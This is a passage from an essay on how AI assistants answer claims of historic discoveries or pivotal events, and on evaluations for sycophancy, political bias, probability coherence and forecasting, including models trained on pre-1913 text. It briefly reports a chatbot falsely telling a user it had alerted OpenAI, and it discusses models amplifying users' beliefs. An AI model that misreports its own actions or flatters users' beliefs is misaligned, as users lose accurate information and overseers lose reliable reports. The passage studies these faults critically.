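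Brooks's theory as a whole was probably too vague to check, but he could have tested its claim about encryption. A friend could have encrypted a short message with standard software and kept the key. If the new mathematics couldn't recover the message, Brooks would have known within a day, before he phoned any government, that it didn't break that encryption. He would have needed to run the test himself, since a chatbot that falsely reports alerting OpenAI might also falsely report running a program.

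Some claims can't be checked quickly. Translating a long proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, might take weeks, and someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one the user meant. A theory in physics needs a prediction that differs from the accepted theory's. If the user can't name any result that would show his theory is wrong, the assistant should tell him that this is the main problem with it.

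Passing a check shows that a claim is correct, but a correct claim may not be historic. The Jacobian counterexample was important because mathematicians had cared about the question for a long time. Many correct new theorems answer questions that nobody had asked, and how much they matter depends on what other people do with them later, just as Danto's rose became prize-winning only when it later won a prize.

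### When the user's state should change the answer

A user who has been up for three nights needs a different response from one who has just had a good idea. But an assistant can't diagnose anyone from a chat, and Brooks had no history of mental illness. *An Echo Chamber of One* notes that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has established that chatbots cause it.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people. Because the rate is so low, an assistant that spotted 90% of these users and wrongly flagged only 5% of everyone else would be right about only 1 in 80 of the people it flagged. The rate is surely higher among users who say they have made a world-changing discovery. If it were 10%, the assistant would be right about two in three, but it would have suggested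 to the third, who was healthy and excited, that he was ill.

A person can be stubbornly wrong without being ill. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes the writer's relative, who rejects the usual theory of evolution and works on and off on books about a replacement that draws on quantum mechanics. The writer has told him he may be a crackpot, and they get along fine. An assistant can be just as frank with someone like that. If it responds to his theory with a helpline number, he will reasonably feel insulted and may move to a chatbot that flatters him.

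The model should therefore change its answer mostly because of how the user is living, and not because of enthusiasm or a grand claim alone. Psych News, from the American Psychiatric Association, groups the warning signs under thought, mood, behaviour and sleep. In a chat, the user might say that he has barely slept for days, that people are watching him because of the discovery, or that he is about to resign or spend his savings. If he talks about suicide or violence, the model should address that before the mathematics.

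Secrecy is another sign. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* warns that someone who tells nobody about their conversations with a chatbot could get into deeper trouble than they would have without the chatbot. Michigan Public describes a man called James, who spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI and treated the project as top secret. He recognised himself while reading about Brooks in the Times and sent the article to friends, who knew he was excited about some AI project but not how far it had gone. They replied that they were sorry. A healthy user loses almost nothing by telling a friend, so an assistant can suggest it without first deciding whether anything is wrong.

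Distress and delusion can also occur separately. Earlier tests had mixed them together, so *Lost in Delusion* (2026) varies them independently in matched conversations. A user may be completely deluded while calm, or have a correct proof while frightened and exhausted. The user's state should therefore change what the assistant deals with first, how much it says and whether it carries on with the project that night, but should hardly change its estimate of how likely the theorem is to be true.

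### A specimen answer

Suppose a user has spent two weeks working with an assistant on a method for finding the prime factors of large numbers. If it worked, the method would break a common kind of encryption. He mentions that he has slept about three hours a night since Tuesday and asks, "Be straight with me. Is this historic?"

> I don't know, and the encouraging things I've said over the past two weeks aren't evidence that it is. Most claims like this turn out to be wrong, but people working with AI have made real discoveries this year, so let's test it. You could ask a friend to generate two 300-digit primes with ordinary software, multiply them and send you only the product. If your method can't find the two primes, it doesn't break this kind of encryption. It's best to run the method on your own computer rather than rely on me for the result. If it does find them, that would be a very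 big deal, and I'll help you write to a cryptographer before you publish anything. I'd hold off on making any big decisions or warning anyone until you've done the test. I'm also a bit worried about how little you're sleeping. The test can wait until tomorrow, so I'd stop here for tonight. Does anyone close to you know what you've been working on?

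## How such answers could be tested

Nobody appears to have published a test of how AI models answer questions about historical importance. To find out whether a model dismisses or amplifies claims that the present is pivotal, a developer has to adapt other tests, mainly those for political bias and sycophancy.

### Three tests that developers run

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, from a charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades every answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five axes, each of which has a counterpart in questions about importance:

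| Axis | What it penalises | A counterpart in an answer about an election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts | "Every generation thinks it's special" |
| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the user's slant | "You're right, everything is at stake" |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | Naming the party that ought to win |
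| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out legitimate views | Giving only one party's account of the stakes |
| Political refusals | Declining without a valid reason | Saying that importance is subjective and stopping there |

Invalidation is close to dismissiveness, and escalation is close to amplification. Escalation was one of the three most common faults, along with personal opinions and one-sided coverage, while invalidation and refusals were rare. Emotionally charged prompts caused most of the faults. These results suggest that amplification is the bigger risk, but the evidence is indirect. Dismissiveness could be much more common when users ask whether an election is the most important ever, because that question invites the reply that people always say this, which a question about immigration doesn't.

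Both axes assess language more than probability, so a calm, polite answer that badly overstated the claim would probably pass on both. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, and search is how headlines calling things "historic" get into an answer.

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts, one leaning left and one leaning right. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, it has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A model loses marks if it writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, ignores counterarguments, or refuses. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. To adapt the test, a developer could ask a model for the best case that the 2026 midterms were historic, then for the best case that they were ordinary, and check whether the two answers are equally thorough.

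The third test, OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, is the broadest. Guo and Wolfe used 596 prompts to cover 225 rules in the Model Spec, fewer than three per rule. Each prompt has a short rubric describing a compliant answer. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer complies if the median grade is 6 or 7. A rubric for the election question could require an estimate, a reason for it and no mockery. But a pass or fail can't distinguish an estimate of 20% from one of 60% unless the rubric specifies which is right. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often people ask similar questions.

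### Who grades, and against what

All three tests use a model as the grader. Forum AI, a startup that tests chatbots on news, objects that the companies are in effect grading themselves, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The same article reports that Forum AI also used its own model as a grader, built with advice from foreign-policy experts. So the dispute is more about who controls the grader than about whether it should be a model.

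A grader could share the fault it is looking for. If developers trained the grader and the tested model on similar text, the grader may accept an empty answer such as "historians will always disagree about this." Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes something similar. When GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, it sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, without any detail. The Claude grader failed those pairs. For questions about importance, such empty answers are among the main faults a test should catch.

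Developers have tried to address the worry that a company might rig its own test. Guo and Wolfe wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the grader gave the same labels when it used the rubric. Anthropic published its method and prompts so that others can rerun them, and it is working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. These steps answer that worry well, but they do less to catch a definition that everyone involved has got wrong.

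Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* quotes Anthropic's concession that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". It also mentions studies in which models that concentrate on accuracy can look biased, because the facts favour one side on some contested issues. OpenAI's axes partly allow for this, since factual disagreement doesn't count as invalidation and one-sided coverage counts as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. But someone still has to decide which questions have several legitimate viewpoints, and for "is this the most important election ever?" that is most of what is in dispute.

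Suppose one user asks a model to explain why the 1860 US election was momentous, and another asks the same about 1924. Two equally long and confident essays would be even-handed, but anyone who read both would come away with the false impression that the elections were equally important.

Forum AI's results suggest that balance and accuracy can come apart in practice too. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives the share of answers with at least one factual error, which can go next to the even-handedness scores that Axios reported in November 2025:

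| Chatbot family | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test | Answers with an error, Forum AI's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 89% | about 9% |
| Gemini | 97% | 25% |
| Claude | 95% | 41% |
| Grok | 96% | 43% |

The least even-handed of the four models made the fewest errors. I wouldn't read much into the ordering, because the tests used different questions and probably different versions of the models. Anthropic has also asked to see the data behind Forum AI's report. Still, a high score for balance doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

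Testing importance claims therefore requires examining the probabilities themselves. Here are five proposed ways to do that. All the example answers are invented.

### Does the probability move with the wording?

One test is to put the same question to the model in three ways. An excited user writes that this is obviously the most important election ever, a neutral user asks whether it is, and a scornful user asks why people keep falling for that claim. The model should give all three users the same estimate of the election's importance, because the facts are the same.

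| Wording | What the user seems to believe | What the model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scornful | 10% | 10% |
| Neutral | 50% | 16% |
| Excited | 90% | 25% |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the model's answer moves by 15 percentage points, but comparing odds is more informative. The user's odds rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, while the model's rise threefold, from 1:9 to 1:3. Since 81 is 3⁴, the model has moved a quarter as far as the user on a logarithmic scale.

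Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) built nearly this test for factual claims in general in *Pander Score*. They gave 18 models 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, with the prompts expressing different degrees of belief in the claim. Assistants seldom volunteer percentages, so two other models read each answer and judge what someone who wrote it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. A price of 20 cents means a probability of 20%. The score is the slope of the model's log-odds against the user's, times 100, so the model in the example scores 25.

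The next table takes a model that tells the scornful user 10% and uses some of the published scores to show what it would tell the excited user if its answer shifted at the model's average rate. Botas and colleagues scored conversational questions separately from instructions, in which the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true.

| Model | Score in conversation | 10% becomes | Score under instruction | 10% becomes |
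| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 28% | 70 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 18% | 65 | 66% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 17% | 34 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 13% | 18 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 10% | 19 | 20% |

The right-hand columns matter because many people will never ask whether the present is pivotal. They will write something like "explain to my family that I'm quitting because this is the decisive moment in history", and the model will either mention the doubtful premise or just write the letter. Every one of the 18 models deferred more under instruction. (Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly matters to the user. A student who asks for debating points isn't owed a correction.)

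The rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves. Two models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. The judges' readings of the answers correlated at 0.77 with people's, which is decent, but the judges could still be wrong about any single answer.

The test questions need careful wording, because small changes can affect how often a model agrees. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models for yes-or-no answers about small and large personal choices, such as what to call a cat. Compared with a plain question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?" but 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?". Almost all the models agreed more with the tentative user than with the confident one. So if a developer tested only "this is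 the most important election ever, right?", a model could seem free of sycophancy but still give way to tentative users.

Parikh also found that answers to the neutral question varied with its wording. "Is Luna the better choice?" got a yes 48% of the time, naming both cats lowered that to 31%, and "Should I go with Luna?" raised it to 71%. A test should therefore use several neutral wordings, or compare the excited and scornful versions directly.

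A model should sometimes change its answer in response to what a user says. A user who reports an event from after the model's knowledge cutoff has supplied evidence, as the people asking about Maduro's capture had. *BASIL* (2025) accounts for this by measuring how far a user's belief shifts a model's stated probability and whether the shift moves that probability further from the value given by Bayes's rule. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) changes only the user's stance and keeps the factual content the same, which is simpler and would suit most questions about importance.

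A model can also get a perfect score on this test by never changing its answer, for example by telling everyone that people say this at every election. Botas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is why one test isn't enough.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

There were 17 US presidential elections from 1960 to 2024. Ask a model, in 17 separate conversations, how likely it is that each was the most important of them. Suppose five of the answers are:

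| Election | Probability that it was the most important of the 17 |
| --- | --- |
| 1980 | 15% |
| 2008 | 15% |
| 2016 | 25% |
| 2020 | 35% |
| 2024 | 40% |
| Total | 130% |

Only one election can rank first, so the five answers are at least 30 points too high in total, even before counting the other twelve elections. Each answer would have seemed reasonable to the person who got it. Suppose the model bought a ticket on each of the five elections, priced at the probability it gave, that paid $1 if that election ranked first. It would spend $1.30 and get back at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses imaginary bets like this to measure how incoherent a forecaster is.

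The check also detects dismissiveness. If a model gives each of the 17 elections a 2% chance of being the most important, each answer sounds prudent, but the total is only 34%. The total should be 100% if the list is complete and there are no ties, so the model has in effect left a 66% chance that none of the elections was the most important.

All 17 questions must name the same period, because several elections can each be "the most important so far" when they happen, and their probabilities can then correctly add up to more than 100%. The check also works for decades, including future ones. For example, a model might tell someone worried about AI that there is a 60% chance the 2020s will be the most pivotal decade of the century, then tell someone worried about the climate that there is a 55% chance it will be the 2030s, which adds up to more than 100%.

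Testers can also check whether a model's probabilities for related claims are consistent. If an election was the most important since 1900, it was also the most important since 1960, so a model shouldn't give the first claim a higher probability than the second. If a model gives a 40% chance that AI will automate research by 2035, and a 20% chance that this is the most influential century if that happens, it should give an 8% chance that both are true.

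These tests are easy to run and don't require waiting for historians' judgments, but they don't measure knowledge. A model that gave each of the 17 elections a probability of 1 in 17 would pass without knowing anything about them.

### Can it tell an ordinary year from a momentous one?

To test whether a model can tell turning points from ordinary years, a developer could give it news summaries written without hindsight and ask it to sort them. For example, the summaries could cover 95 ordinary years and five that historians treat as turning points, drawn from various countries.

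| Model | Turning points found | Ordinary years wrongly picked | Share of all 100 it gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls every year pivotal | 5 of 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Calls no year pivotal | 0 of 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Tries to tell them apart | 4 of 5 | 10 | 89% |

The most useful model comes second on the last measure, the one most people would look at first. Precision and recall, the measures from the diplomatic cables study, compare the models more fairly. The third model has a recall of 80% and a precision of 4 in 14, or 29%. As with the cables, testing on a balanced mixture would make the model look far better than it is.

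Models are trained on history books, so a summary of Germany in 1933 would test their memory. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose less famous countries and disguise the names, or use events from after the model's training cutoff.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well models recognise 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. Recognition depended mostly on how high public attention peaked, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. A model working from memory may therefore mistake years that drew intense public attention for important ones. A good test would make the ordinary years harder to identify by including some full of scandals and celebrity trials that led to nothing.

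Models may also favour the present simply because it is the present. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), researchers had seven models rank search results and changed only the dates on them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the ranking, in one case by 95 places. Those models were older and their task was different, but the method is easy to adapt. A tester could show a model the same summary dated 1987 and dated this year, and check whether it rates the second as more pivotal. When Trabelsi and colleagues changed only a job's title, from one outside AI to a matching one in AI, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. A tester could change the subject in a similar way, by describing a technology's adoption, cost and effects and naming it as AI in half of the prompts.

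### Forecasts that come due

The most reliable check is to ask about something that will or won't happen by a set date, such as "Will both parliaments ratify this peace agreement within six months?", rather than "Is this peace agreement historic?"

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and always saying 50% gets 0.25.

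Suppose a model makes ten forecasts and two of the events happen:

| Forecaster | Forecast for the two that happen | Forecast for the eight that don't | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplifies everything | 90% | 90% | 0.65 |
| Dismisses everything | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Quotes the base rate | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Weighs the specific evidence | 60% | 10% | 0.04 |

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.20 by saying zero and 0.25 by saying 50%, where lower is better. The base-rate row is the benchmark, because a model that can't score better than it has learned nothing from the specific evidence.

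But the second forecaster loses little by dismissing everything, and with rarer events the penalty almost disappears. If 1 event in 100 happens, always saying 0% scores 0.0100 and always saying 1% scores 0.0099. A developer who trained a model on many such questions would hardly notice if it began giving every rare event a 0% chance. A better test would use questions with odds closer to even and count the missed events separately.

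The questions also have to resolve after the model's training cutoff, or the model may remember the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) calls this leakage and proposes a way to estimate how much it inflates a model's score, so that researchers can subtract it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that the problem goes beyond remembered facts, because models learn from accounts written after an event, which already include its consequences.

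Passing this test would show that a model can predict an event's likely consequences over the next few months, but not that it can judge the event's importance. Those consequences are only part of what makes an event important, though they are the only part anyone can grade within a product's lifetime.

### Asking a model from 1913

Researchers have begun to train language models only on text from before some past date, which may offer a way to test such answers without waiting to see what happens. In principle, someone could ask a model whose training text ends in 1913 which events of that year will prove historic, then compare its answers with what historians wrote later.

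The test would start with a long list of events from the newspapers of 1913, including those since forgotten. The model would estimate each event's probability of appearing in a history book fifty years later. For a model too weak to answer, testers could compare the probabilities it assigns to two continuations, such as "this will long be remembered" and "this will soon be forgotten". The answer key would be a later selection by historians, as in the cables study. If historians kept 10 of 1,000 events, and three of those were among the ten events the model rated most likely, 30% of its picks would be correct, compared with an average of 1% for random picks.

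The 2026 papers on such models measure something simpler. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on English text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times and measured how hard the words were for the model to predict. The difficulty rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran much the same test on their own model, TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The difficulty also rose around that model's cutoff, but stayed flat for a modern model.

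These results show that the cutoffs mostly work, but not whether the models can recognise importance. Both lists contain only events that people still remember, so a model's surprise at the moon landing, however great, doesn't show how it would have judged the many events that came to nothing.

An anecdote about a third model, Ranke-4B, comes closer. *On what data is it trained?*, an online comment on the project, quotes its developers as saying that their 1913 version answers with Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions when someone asks about the gravest dangers to peace. Newspapers in 1913 worried about many things, so we can't tell whether this answer shows foresight or is just part of a long list of dangers unless we also know which of the model's other answers included dangers that never materialised.

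The closest thing to a real test of importance concerns scientific papers. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used five models to measure how surprising more than two million papers were, all published just after the models' training ended. The most surprising papers were overrepresented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted. Surprise therefore suggested that a paper might be received unusually, but not whether it would be celebrated or discounted. In the humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work was the most celebrated. The effects on reviewers were also small, and the correlation between surprise and a paper's average rating was as low as 0.03 for some models.

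### Small libraries and leaks

The first obstacle is that there isn't much old text. Levine and colleagues had 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Luo and colleagues had 54 billion. Other languages have far less. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, relies on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Much of the text is also poor quality. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine-read scans as from human-transcribed text, though simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Better scanning software is itself a modern model and sometimes inserts modern facts.

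The resulting models often fail to recall even famous events from before their cutoffs. When Luo and colleagues asked about such events, TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of them, and the larger model, talkie, did so for 34.5%. A model can't judge how much an event mattered if it can't recall what happened.

The second obstacle is leakage. An earlier version of talkie described Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which began in 1933, and the current version can give some details of the Second World War. TypewriterLM produced some information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this information to a periodical that began before 1913. The library's catalogue had filed its later volumes under the starting date.

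Both models showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of later events, but even that little may matter for this purpose. From one stray history of the First World War, a 1913 model would learn which of that year's events to pick, and a quiz about later events might never reveal the leak. Later knowledge can also leak in when developers train the raw model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during that step, and they report that one version began answering in listicles. Luo and colleagues instead built every training answer from the words of a document written before 1913.

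Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 would be much easier than training one on old text, but *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove the model's knowledge of later events. The paper also points out that a model trained on old text can't establish what people of the time believed, because the written record comes from a minority of them.

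*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930, with answers from texts of the period. Of the open models tested, talkie did best when models were scored on how probable they rated the right answers. When models wrote their own answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 71% on passages written to suit a particular time and place, and talkie scored 33%. So at present, the models that could explain why an event of 1913 will matter have been trained on text about what happened next, and the models without that training explain such things poorly.

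Marking the explanations would also be hard. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), three expert readers judged whether passages could plausibly have come from 1914. They agreed 79% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and they often had to look things up. A test that asks for probabilities and compares them with a fixed list of events avoids these problems, but it can't show whether the model had good reasons.

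A later cutoff would solve some of these problems, because recent text is plentiful, clean and reliably dated. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, one for each recent cutoff year, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. But historians have hardly begun to study the 2010s, so the predictions of a model that stops in 2015 could not yet be checked against their judgment. A cutoff in the 1970s might be the best compromise, if someone can assemble enough text from before it. The cables study had both the documents and the historians' verdict for that decade.
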